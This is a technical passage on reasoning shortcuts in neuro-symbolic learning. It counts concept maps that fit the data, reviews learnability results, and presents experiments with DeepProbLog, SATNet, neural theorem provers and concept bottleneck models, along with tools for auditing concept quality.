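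When the network may learn any map and the data covers every combination, an answer that follows from M combinations multiplies the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ. Including the green light in the driving task gives two combinations for "proceed" and six for "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 maps fit. For the addition of two digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit if the network processes both images together. If it processes each image separately, only the correct map fits, because the sum of two equal digits, such as 7 + 7 = 14, identifies the digit. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also counted the maps for the full set of driving rules in BDD-OIA. For just the decisions to move forward or stop, the count is 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, a number with almost 700 digits.

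These numbers don't give the probability that training ends in a shortcut, since some maps may be much easier for a network to learn than others. The all-zeros reading shows that even one shortcut can be a problem. Software can do the counting for tasks that are too large or irregular to count by hand.

### All the architectures share the same deterministic shortcuts

Take an image with a pedestrian and no red light, and a network that is certain it shows a red light and no pedestrian. The label is "stop". This is how the four designs from the previous section respond:

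| Design | Calculation for the misread image | Loss from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | The probability of "stop" is 1 | −ln 1 = 0 |
| Semantic loss | The probability that the rule holds is 1 | −ln 1 = 0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | The product "or" gives 1 + 0 − 1 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Abductive learning | The reading already fits "stop", so the reasoner returns it unchanged | −ln 1 = 0 |

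The loss cannot go any lower, so none of the designs pushes the network to change the concepts it assigns. The same is true for every deterministic shortcut and every training example. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic optima. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues state the result for all inference layers that agree with the rules whenever the concepts are certain. A deterministic map always produces certain concepts, so all such layers give the same answers for it.

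The averaging operator in Logic Tensor Networks doesn't quite meet this condition, since it can score a correct, fully certain reading below 1. But for a given sum, it gives the same score to every fully certain reading that fits, so it doesn't favour the correct one either.

Switching from fuzzy to probabilistic logic, from constraints to proofs, or from a penalty to a reasoning layer leaves the same deterministic shortcuts possible, as long as the rules, the data and the concept extractor stay the same. These choices can still affect which of the concept mappings that fit the data a network learns, as the optimiser did in Gao and Jiang's experiments.

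### What the inference layer does change

A network can spread probability over several readings of an image. For an image labelled "stop", it could assign a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". Both readings lead to "stop", so a layer that sums over readings gives that answer a probability of 1. The network has then learned a mixed shortcut, a combination of several deterministic maps. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that, for layers based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of maps that fit the labels also fits them. A single deterministic shortcut therefore creates infinitely many mixed ones, since it can combine with the correct map in any proportion.

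The inference layer determines whether a particular mixture counts as a shortcut. A fuzzy layer receives only the values 0.5 for `red_light` and 0.5 for `pedestrian`. The product "or" of these values is 0.75, so Logic Tensor Networks penalise the mixture. The Gödel "or" gives 0.5, while the Łukasiewicz "or" gives 1 and so accepts the mixture. A version of DeepProbLog that treats the concepts as independent also computes 0.75, because it cannot represent that exactly one of the two hazards is present. It accepts other mixtures, such as `red_light` at 1 and `pedestrian` at 0.5, which give "stop" a probability of 1.

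Since layers differ on mixtures, removing every deterministic shortcut might still leave some mixed ones. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give a condition that rules this out, called extremality. Take two concept combinations c and c′ that lead to different answers, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The layer satisfies extremality if

max β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max β(c), max β(c′))

where each max β is the value the layer gives to its most probable answer. In other words, mixing readings that disagree about the answer must make the system less certain of it. For example, the digits 0 and 1 add up to 1, and the digits 0 and 2 add up to 2. A probabilistic layer that receives an equal mixture of the two readings gives each sum a probability of 0.5, compared with 1 for either reading alone.

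A network can't reach the lowest loss if it mixes in a deterministic map that gives wrong answers, so every map in an optimal mixture must fit the data by itself. If the correct map is the only deterministic map that fits, an optimal mixture can contain only that map. Under the three assumptions behind the count, a system that satisfies extremality, has no deterministic shortcuts and fits the answers perfectly must therefore have learned the correct concepts.

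According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, extremality holds for probabilistic layers, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators. The Łukasiewicz "or" seems to be an exception. An equal mixture of "neither hazard" and "both hazards" gives each concept a value of 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds these values to get 1, so the layer predicts "stop" with the same certainty as if both hazards were definitely present.

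### When answers are enough to learn the concepts

The counts assume unlimited data and perfect training. Learning theory addresses the more practical question of whether few wrong answers guarantee few wrong concepts, and how many examples that guarantee requires. Three analyses reach different conclusions because their assumptions about the network differ.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, assume that one classifier reads each of the M items in an example separately, as when the same network reads both digits. They also assume that the items are independent draws from one distribution, that the rules are known, and that some classifier in the class under consideration gets every answer right. Their condition, M-unambiguity, requires that when all M items in an example have the same value, the rules give a different answer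 for each value. Addition meets this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 8s make 16. Multiplication does too, but XOR fails because 00 and 11 both give 0.

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning the concepts from answers under every distribution of items. It is necessary because the data might contain only one kind of item. If all the bits in the XOR data are 0, a network that reads them all as 1 gives the correct answer every time, so no example can correct it.

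This calculation shows why the condition is sufficient. Suppose a fraction q of all items are 3s that the network reads as 8s. Since the items are independent, a fraction qᴹ of examples consist entirely of such items. The network gets all of these wrong because it gives the answer for M 8s instead of M 3s, so the share of wrong answers is at least qᴹ. If only 0.01% of the answers are wrong, q can be at most 1% with two items per example and 10% with four. In general, the concept error is at most proportional to the Mth root of the answer error.

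The number of examples needed to bring the concept error below ε grows roughly like c²ᴹ⁻²/εᴹ, where M is the number of items and c is the number of values each can take. For two digits and an error of 1%, this factor is a million. It falls to 1/ε, or a hundred, if the rules also guarantee that changing one particular item always changes the answer. This is true of sums but not of products, because changing one digit makes no difference when another is 0.

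The assumptions exclude many realistic tasks. The two-sum example passes the test for addition but still has 59 shortcuts, because its digits are not independent (a 4 always appears with a 5). The driving task falls outside the analysis because its concepts are different properties of the same image, not separate items for one classifier. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, add that the condition requires examples with M identical values to be valid inputs, which they often aren't, as in Sudoku, where a row never contains nine 5s.

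In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) make almost no assumptions about the network and reach a much more pessimistic result. As Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain it, the analysis starts from the complexity of the knowledge, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. In the two-concept driving task, "proceed" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If both labels are equally common, the complexity is 2. The maximum is 3, which would require every label to identify a single combination.

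Below the maximum, a network can have zero answer loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts, and the rules allow that probability to approach zero. But the proof assumes a network that can learn any mapping from inputs to concepts, and it shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training will find one. Since nearly every task of practical interest is below the maximum, the theorem by itself hardly separates risky tasks from safe ones.

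In experiments, Yang, Wei and colleagues found that the shortcut risk was lower when the knowledge was more complex, both for abductive learning and for other neuro-symbolic methods. They also found that results depend strongly on the distance function, which decides which of the fitting readings an abductive reasoner returns. A good choice of function can reduce the risk without changing the list of deterministic shortcuts.

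He and Li make the intermediate assumption that the network already sorts its inputs into the right groups, with all the 3s in one and all the 8s in another, and only has to learn which name belongs to which group. Pretraining can bring a network close to this state. Each training example then constrains the names, and the whole task becomes a constraint satisfaction problem. The concepts are learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution.

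Suppose the names are 0 to 3 and the data contains only the products 0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3. The groups of 0s and 2s can have only their correct names, but the groups of 1s and 3s could swap names, so the problem has two solutions and the task is not learnable. He and Li also show that, with unlimited data, the expected concept error is at most d/L, where L is the number of concept values and d is the number of groups whose name differs between solutions. Here d is 2 and L is 4, so the bound is 50%.

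This test accounts for which combinations occur in the data, so it correctly identifies the two-sum example as ambiguous. However, it assumes that the groups are already correct, so it does not cover shortcuts in which the network fails to form separate groups, such as classifying every image as 0.

### How often trained systems learn shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested whether three architectures learn shortcuts in practice. In the first experiment, they used data containing every combination of concepts and trained each architecture repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. The table shows how many of these models had learned a shortcut.

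| System | XOR of three bits | Addition of two digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

In the XOR task, the network received the true bits as its input, so poor perception can't explain the result. It learned to output different bits with the same XOR. When the researchers made the networks read each bit or image separately, none of the models learned a shortcut on either task. With only two bits, one shortcut would have remained, because flipping both leaves their XOR unchanged, whereas flipping all three bits changes it.

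In the next experiments, the networks always read each image separately, but the training data contained only some of the possible pairs. One task used 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and none of the 16 combined an even digit with an odd one. The other used only three pairs (0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3), with labels for their sums, their products or both. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell lists the score for answers first, then the score for concepts.

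| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums, 3 pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products, 3 pairs | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products, 3 pairs | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

On the 16 pairs, two of the systems added almost perfectly while misreading nearly every digit. The sums connect the five even digits so tightly that a network that misreads one must misread the other four to keep its answers correct. For example, it can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. It then computes 0 + 6 as 5 + 1 and 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, and both answers are correct. The odd digits have similar alternatives, so a network that has learned a shortcut for both groups should have a concept score close to zero.

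The three sums leave exactly one shortcut, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and so gets every digit wrong. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not fit even the answers well here, so they failed partly because of ordinary training problems. Among the products, the label for 0 × 2 gives no information about the 2, because 0 times any digit is 0. Networks trained with the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks never read that digit correctly. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products, and all three systems found it.

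The architectures differed more in how they responded to remedies. On the 16 pairs, the researchers added concept labels for two of the ten digits and a term that favors using all ten digits equally often. This raised the concept score to 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 88.0 for DeepProbLog, but only to 41.5 for the semantic loss. The researchers suggest that the semantic loss benefited less because it predicts the answer with a separate neural layer, which gives the system more freedom.

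The last experiment used the full BDD-OIA dataset, with 21 concepts, four possible actions and 16,000 training images. It tested only DeepProbLog, because that was the only one of the three systems that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules. Trained on the actions alone, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same concepts for every image. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 but the action score fell to 68.2, so choosing between the two versions by action score would have selected the one with worse concepts. The remaining errors were partly due to the labels, since many images that called for a left turn had the relevant concepts marked as absent.

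## Reasoning inside the network and rules learned from data

In some neuro-symbolic systems, the network itself does the reasoning, without a separate reasoner that applies fixed rules. It usually has to learn the rules too. The designer then doesn't have to write them, but loses the one part of the system that a designer could vouch for. If the network learns the rules and the concepts from the same data, errors in one can hide errors in the other.

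### Neural theorem provers: matching by similarity

Suppose a database of family relations contains this rule:

```
grandfatherOf(X, Y) ← fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).
```

An ordinary prover can use it to answer a question about `grandfatherOf` but not one about `grandpaOf`, because a single mismatch between symbols ends the proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced this exact comparison with a measure of similarity. In their neural theorem prover, every predicate and every constant has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Two symbols with vectors a and b match to the degree

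match(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the vectors. Identical vectors have a match of 1, vectors 0.1 apart a match of 0.90, and vectors 2 apart a match of 0.14. In the same way, `situatedIn(X, Y)` can match `locatedIn(london, uk)`, an example from *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019).

Suppose the database also contains the facts `fatherOf(abe, homer)` and `parentOf(homer, bart)`, and the query is `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`. The prover compares the query with the rule's conclusion. X and Y take the values `abe` and `bart`, as in ordinary logic, and the two predicates match with a score of, say, 0.90. The prover then has to prove `fatherOf(abe, Z)`, which matches the first fact with a score of 1 and sets Z to `homer`. The remaining condition, `parentOf(homer, bart)`, matches the second fact, also with a score of 1. The proof's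 score is the lowest of these match scores, 0.90, and the query's score is that of its highest-scoring proof.

These are the Gödel operators again, and their training signal is sparse because training corrects only the weakest match in the best proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained the prover together with ComplEx, a network that scores individual facts without proofs. On a database of kinship terms, the prover alone ranked the true fact first in 48% of test cases, compared with 70% for ComplEx and 76% for the jointly trained prover.

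The prover can also learn rules. The designer supplies a template such as `r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)`, in which r, s and t are vectors without names. After training, the system replaces each vector with the closest known predicate and prints the result. On a database of countries, it recovered these rules, among others:

```
0.90  locatedIn(X, Y) ← locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y).
0.63  locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y).
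```

Both are readable, but the numbers are easy to misinterpret. The 0.63 is the weakest match between the rule's vectors and the predicates printed in their place. It therefore measures how well the printed rule describes what the network computes, not the share of countries that lie in the same region as their neighbour. A low value means that at least one printed predicate only roughly matches its vector.

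The symbols in such a database come from people, so the prover doesn't have to ground them in images. Their meanings can still drift, since training may move two different relations so close together that a proof succeeds only by matching one to the other. A reader can catch this by checking the matches used in the proof.

Matching symbols by similarity makes the search much larger. An ordinary prover abandons a branch when two symbols differ, but here every symbol matches every other to some degree. The countries database has 1,158 facts, so a rule with two conditions allows about 1.3 million ways of pairing conditions with facts. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) considered the original design unusable on real-world data and kept only the most promising proofs. The final score depends only on the best proof, so it stays the same as long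 as that proof is kept.

### Neural Logic Machines: rules as operations on tables

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) represents predicates as tensors, or arrays of numbers. A property such as `IsGround` is a list with one number per object, and a relation such as `On` is a table with one number per pair of objects. Each number stands for the probability that the property or relation holds.

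Their main example is a world of blocks, where a block can be moved if nothing is on top of it:

```
Moveable(x) ← not IsGround(x), not (there is a y with On(y, x)).
```

To imitate this rule, the machine first removes the variable y from the `On` table. For each x, it takes the highest value of `On(y, x)` over all y, which corresponds to "there is a y on x". (The lowest value would correspond to "every y is on x".) A small neural network then takes the values for each object and returns a new one. With block B on block A, and A on the ground, the result should be:

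| Object | IsGround | Something on top | Moveable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Block A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine can also add a variable by copying values. For example, a valid move of x onto y requires `Moveable(x)` and `Placeable(y)`, so the machine turns both lists into tables over pairs before combining them. Several layers of such operations can imitate a chain of rules, and the number of layers limits the length of the chain.

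The machine learns its rules through training, which adjusts the small networks until the final tables agree with the labels or, in tasks such as the blocks world, until the machine's actions earn rewards. Because the same small network handles every object, the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects. Dong and colleagues trained the machine on families of 20 people and got perfect results on families of 100. A neural network without this logical structure fell from 99.9% to 59.8% when deciding whether a person has a father. In the blocks world, the machine trained with at most 12 blocks and solved every test with 50. However, the tables grow quickly. A three-place relation over 1,000 objects has about a billion entries, and Dong and colleagues expect the method to work only with fewer than about 1,000 objects.

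A person can read the input and output predicates, but little in between. A layer may produce 8 or 16 new, unnamed predicates of each size, and the rules that connect them are spread across the weights. Dong and colleagues leave extracting readable rules to future work. They recognised selection sort and bubble sort in some of the learned sorting procedures, but only from how the machine behaved.

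### SATNet: constraints learned through a relaxed solver

SATNet learns constraints, starting from maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Sudoku needs 729 variables, nine for each of the 81 cells. One variable, for example, is "the top left cell contains a 3". A clause might be "this cell does not contain a 3, or it does not contain a 7". The clauses can be written as a matrix with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. The row for this clause has −1 in the columns for its two variables and 0 in the others. A variable that appears without "not" would have a 1.

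SATNet treats the entries of this matrix as weights to learn, so they are no longer limited to −1, 0 and 1. It also lets the variables take values between true and false. Given the known cells, a solver finds the best values for the unknown ones. Derivatives then flow back to the matrix and to any network that supplied the known cells.

A person can read the cell values that go into and come out of SATNet, but the learned matrix is hard to translate into rules because its entries needn't correspond to clean clauses. Some of its columns also belong to auxiliary variables, which work as scratch memory and have no assigned meaning. In practice, people can find out what SATNet has learned by giving it boards and looking at its solutions.

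In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others. When the digits were given as symbols, it solved 98.3% of the test boards, although nobody had programmed the rules. They then replaced the digits with MNIST images and put an image classifier in front of SATNet. This version solved 63.2%, close to an estimated ceiling of 74.8%. The ceiling is the chance that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy correctly reads all the given digits on a board, which has 36.2 of them on average. Conventional networks solved none. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference. It seemed to show that a system could learn to read digits and play Sudoku together from solved boards alone.

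### The leaked labels

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that SATNet's digit classifier had been learning from digit labels. The training loss compared all 81 output cells with the solved board, including the cells given in the puzzle. This is harmless with symbolic input, because SATNet copies the given cells unchanged and they are always right. With images, the given cells contain the classifier's guesses, so comparing them with the solution gave the classifier the correct label for every digit image, about 326,000 labels over the 9,000 boards.

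Chang and colleagues ran the original code ten times, then removed the given cells from the loss and ran it again. The table shows the average share of test boards solved.

| Training loss | Digits as symbols | Digits as images |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, as in the original code | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Only the cells to be filled in | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Without the leak, the classifier never classified digits better than chance. Even with it, eight of the ten runs failed completely, which explains the low average of 11.9%. In the two successful runs, SATNet began to solve boards only after the classifier had learned the digits from the leaked labels.

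Marconato, Morettin and colleagues list this study among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. Strictly speaking, it shows a different failure, because a shortcut produces correct answers, while SATNet without the leak solved none of its training boards either. The digits filled into a row narrow down what the images in that row can show, but SATNet did not learn to use this information.

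Chang and colleagues also tried a much easier test, in which a classifier reads one digit image and SATNet only has to learn which of ten inputs goes with which of ten outputs. When both parts learned at the same rate, nine out of ten runs failed, and the average accuracy was 19.9%. Slowing down the classifier's learning raised this to 96.3%, and further adjustments raised it to 99.1%. A plain network without SATNet averaged 72.1%. None of the versions they tested could solve visual Sudoku. Passing the easier test also doesn't prove that each of the classifier's ten outputs stands for the intended digit, because SATNet can undo any one-to-one renaming of the digits.

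### Repairing SATNet

*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) presents a method for solving visual Sudoku without labels for the given digits. The method first sorts the digit images into nine groups by appearance alone, with about 96% accuracy, and trains a classifier to recognise the groups. At this stage the system can tell the groups apart but has no mapping from groups to digits.

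To match each group to a digit, they trained SATNet with a loss that compares its predictions for each group with the labels for each digit in the cells to be filled in, and rewards any consistent pairing. SATNet got only 22.3% of the cells right at this stage, but that was enough to identify the correct pairing. They then kept this pairing fixed and trained the whole system in the usual way.

| Version | Boards solved | Given digits read correctly |
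|---|---|---|
| Original SATNet, with the leak | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| Original SATNet, without the leak | 0% | 11.6% |
| Repaired SATNet, without the leak | 64.8% | 98.9% |

The repaired system solved 62.8% without a "proofreading" layer in front of SATNet. Topan and colleagues also traced the failed runs of the original system mostly to its implementation, including a small bug in the gradient calculation. They used a corrected version for the comparison.

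The repair depends on accurate grouping. It stopped working below about 88% accuracy, and four of ten runs of the grouping algorithm ended below that level. Handwritten digits are unusually easy to group by appearance. Grouping photographs of traffic scenes this way is more likely to separate day from night than scenes with a red light from scenes without one.

The digits' names had to come from the labelled cells, because the rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike. Topan and colleagues confirmed that SATNet had learned this symmetry. When they renamed the digits on symbolic boards, its accuracy stayed the same without retraining. The constraints can therefore be good even when the digits' names are arbitrary. The grouping step produces the sorted inputs that He and Li's analysis assumes, and the labelled cells then determine the names.

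### Learning rules that people can read

Other systems keep the concepts explicit and learn only how the concepts connect to answers, in a form people can inspect. Inductive logic programming, the older symbolic version of this idea, searches for a program that entails the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The search space grows exponentially, so researchers have looked for ways to use gradients instead.

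Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, modified Neural Logic Machines for this purpose. They replaced each small neural network with units that compute a fuzzy "and" or "or". A unit with two inputs computes, for "and",

(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …) · (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)

where the P are the available predicates and each set of weights adds up to 1. If nearly all the weight in the first bracket is on "not IsGround" and nearly all in the second is on "nothing on top", the unit is the rule for `Moveable`, and a person can copy it out as a clause. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 between two predicates has no such translation, so Zimmer and colleagues use training techniques that lead to readable solutions. They report that the extracted programs are faster and need less memory in use than systems that can't be read.

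Such a system can also invent predicates. One of their examples defines even numbers with the help of a new relation, `Succ2`, between numbers two apart:

```
Even(X) ← Zero(X).
Even(X) ← Succ2(X, Y), Even(Y).
Succ2(X, Y) ← Succ(X, Z), Succ(Z, Y).
```

The last line gives the invented symbol a precise meaning, provided `Succ` is correctly grounded. An unnamed table inside a Neural Logic Machine has no such definition.

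Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a simpler inference layer. A network predicts a set of named concepts, and a layer that people can inspect, often a weighted sum, turns them into an answer. A model for the driving task might learn this score and stop the car whenever it is positive:

score = 3 · red_light + 3 · pedestrian + 0 · green_light − 2

A reader can see that either hazard is enough to stop the car and that the green light has no effect. Marra, Genevès and colleagues note that these models typically need labels for the concepts, though some newer versions get them from vision-language models.

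### Concept leakage

In concept leakage, a concept's values contain information about the answer beyond what the concept means. This can happen even when the values are always correct after rounding.

Suppose some training images show a police officer waving cars through a red light, so the correct answer is "proceed". The model has no concept for police officers. If it learns concepts and answers together, it can set `red_light` to 0.95 for an ordinary red light and to 0.65 when an officer is present. Both values count as "true", so testing the concepts reveals no mistake. But the score is 0.85 for the ordinary red light and −0.05 with the officer, and the car proceeds only when the officer is present.

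A user who sees 0.65 would assume that the network had trouble detecting the light. If the user corrects the value to 1, the score rises to 1 and the car wrongly stops. The explanation is therefore misleading even though the light is red.

Rounding the concept values before they reach the inference layer closes this channel, but it has the same drawbacks as in classical logic. Fixed rules leave less room for leakage because the designer has already decided how to treat a value of 0.65. If the layer is learned, training can produce a threshold that uses the hidden information.

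### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Leakage adds meaning to a concept. A learned inference layer can also compensate for concepts that are wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a joint reasoning shortcut.

Their example is a variant of digit addition in which the system only has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. With the correct rule fixed, this task already has shortcuts, such as reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Suppose the rule has to be learned too, and the training data contains no pairs in which an even digit comes first and an odd digit second. The system can then read the digits as 0 and 1 and subtract them:

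| First digit | Second digit | Learned concepts | Correct answer (1 = odd) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | Odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

The system fits all the training data with wrong concepts and a wrong rule, and it fails on every pair of the missing kind.

Some differences from the designer's version are harmless. Training without concept labels can't teach a network the usual names of the digits. If the network swaps the names of 3 and 7, and its learned rules swap them too, a user can rename them. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution in which each learned concept corresponds to one true concept after a reversible renaming and the rules undo that renaming. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other solution that fits the training answers perfectly, whether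 the concepts, the rules or both are wrong.

### How many more shortcuts there are

With fixed rules, counting shortcuts means counting the concept maps α that fit the data. With learned rules, one has to count pairs of a map α and a rule table β such that

β(α(g)) = β*(g), for every g that occurs in the training data

where β* is the correct rule, and then subtract the pairs that differ from the correct solution only by renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues did this for the odd-or-even task with small sets of digits, always assuming that the network processes each digit separately.

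| Number of digits | Fixed rules | Learned rules | Learned rules, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

Most of the large numbers in the third column come from parts of the rule table that the system never uses. With four digits, the table has 16 entries. If the network reads every digit as one of two values, training determines four of these entries, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill the other 12 without changing any answer. The last column counts all of these as one solution. By that count, learning the rules doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

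The smaller count better reflects how the system behaves. The larger count matters to anyone who reads the table as a statement of the rules or reuses it with another concept extractor, because unused entries look the same as used ones.

Learning rules from data doesn't always create shortcuts. Ordinary addition, for example, has none if the data contains all pairs of digits and the network processes each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that when a task has no shortcuts, a system that fits the answers perfectly learns the intended concepts and rules, provided its inference layer satisfies extremality.

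They then compared systems on both tasks, using all combinations of digits for training. Deep Symbolic Learning learns the rules as a truth table and reasons with fuzzy logic. The results table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the answers, the concepts and the rules. To score the rules, they fed the true concepts into the learned inference layer, after finding the best renaming of the concepts.

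| System | Addition: answers / concepts / rules | Odd or even: answers / concepts / rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rules | 98 / 99 / given | 99 / 43 / given |
| Concept bottleneck model, no concept labels | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |

On the addition task, the systems learned both the digits and the rules of arithmetic from the sums. On the odd-or-even task, they answered well, but their learned rules were about as good as guessing. The last two systems had merged the ten digits into very few categories, which is consistent with reading them only as odd or even. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple solutions in training. Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule didn't prevent shortcuts, but it left far more of the digits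 recognisable. On a task with images of coloured shapes, the two systems with learned rules scored 99 for answers, about 20 for concepts and 1 for rules.

### Correct concepts, wrong rules

Labelling the concepts solves only half the problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even data without the even-then-odd pairs. They added labels for all the digits, examples that train the inference layer to give the correct answer for the true digits, or both.

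| Additional training labels | Answers, familiar pairs | Rules, familiar pairs | Answers, missing pairs | Rules, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 55 | 1 | 47 |
| Rules only | 99 | 56 | 1 | 58 |
| Concepts only | 97 | 88 | 40 | 31 |
| Concepts and rules | 97 | 95 | 97 | 69 |

With concept labels, the rule score on digit pairs seen in training rose from 55 to 88. But 25 of the 100 pairs never occur in training, and the model got most of these wrong because the correct answers can't be inferred from labels for individual digits. Labels for the rules alone didn't help, because the layer then received wrong concepts. The model answered the missing pairs well only when it had both kinds of labels, and its rule score still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

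The same can happen if two concepts nearly always occur together. Suppose that in every training image with a red light, the car ahead has its brake lights on. A concept bottleneck model could recognise both perfectly and still base its decision on the brake lights. It would then drive through a red light on an empty road. Both concepts would pass if tested separately, so the problem would show up only in the weights or on an image of a red light with no car ahead.

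### When learned rules are worth the risk

The main reason to learn rules from data is that people may be unable to write them by hand. The neural theorem prover learned from a medical database that relations such as "interacts with" can be chained, without an expert specifying this. Handwritten rules can also be wrong, and Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can reduce accuracy and push a model away from the patterns in the data.

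Gradient training can also tolerate noise better than strict inductive logic programming, where one mislabelled example can exclude the correct program because the program has to agree with every example. In gradient training, the same example only adds a little to the loss. Rules with exceptions are still usable. For example, the rule that neighbouring countries are in the same region was useful for predicting where a country lies, even though it is not always true.

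These gains are small when the rules are already known. A conventional Sudoku solver with the rules built in solves every board, while SATNet needed 9,000 examples to solve 98.3% and couldn't ground its symbols from images without further help. The rules of traffic law and arithmetic are also known, and fixing them removes many shortcuts and gives the auditor something dependable to check the concepts against.

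If the rules are unknown, the safer design uses labelled concepts and a readable inference layer, and marks the combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. An expert who couldn't have written all the rules may still recognise a wrong one. Designers can also combine handwritten and learned rules. Rocktäschel and Riedel's prover accepts both, so experts can specify the rules they are sure of and leave the rest to training.

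## Testing whether concepts carry their intended meaning

A system can give correct answers even if its concepts are wrong, so an auditor has to test the concepts separately. The auditor can run the first tests before training, because the rules, the training data and the way the network processes its input determine which shortcuts are possible. After training, the auditor can check what the network has learned against a sample of inputs with labelled concepts. Without such labels, the auditor can still look for ambiguity by comparing several trained networks, or use a system designed to indicate when its concepts are uncertain.

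### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts and of tools for finding them. One of the tools, countrss, counts the concept maps that give the correct answer for every training example. It represents each map as a table of zeros and ones. This is the table for a driving system that swaps red lights and pedestrians:

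| True situation | `red_light` true | `red_light` false | `pedestrian` true | `pedestrian` false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tool writes a logical formula that only the fitting tables satisfy, and a program called a model counter counts the formula's solutions. If the count is 1, only the correct map fits. A higher count means that the task has shortcuts.

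Bortolotti and colleagues applied it to two rules about three bits. AND gives 1 if all three bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of them are.

| Training data | Maps that fit AND | Maps that fit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if its answer is 1, 336 if it is 0 | 192 |

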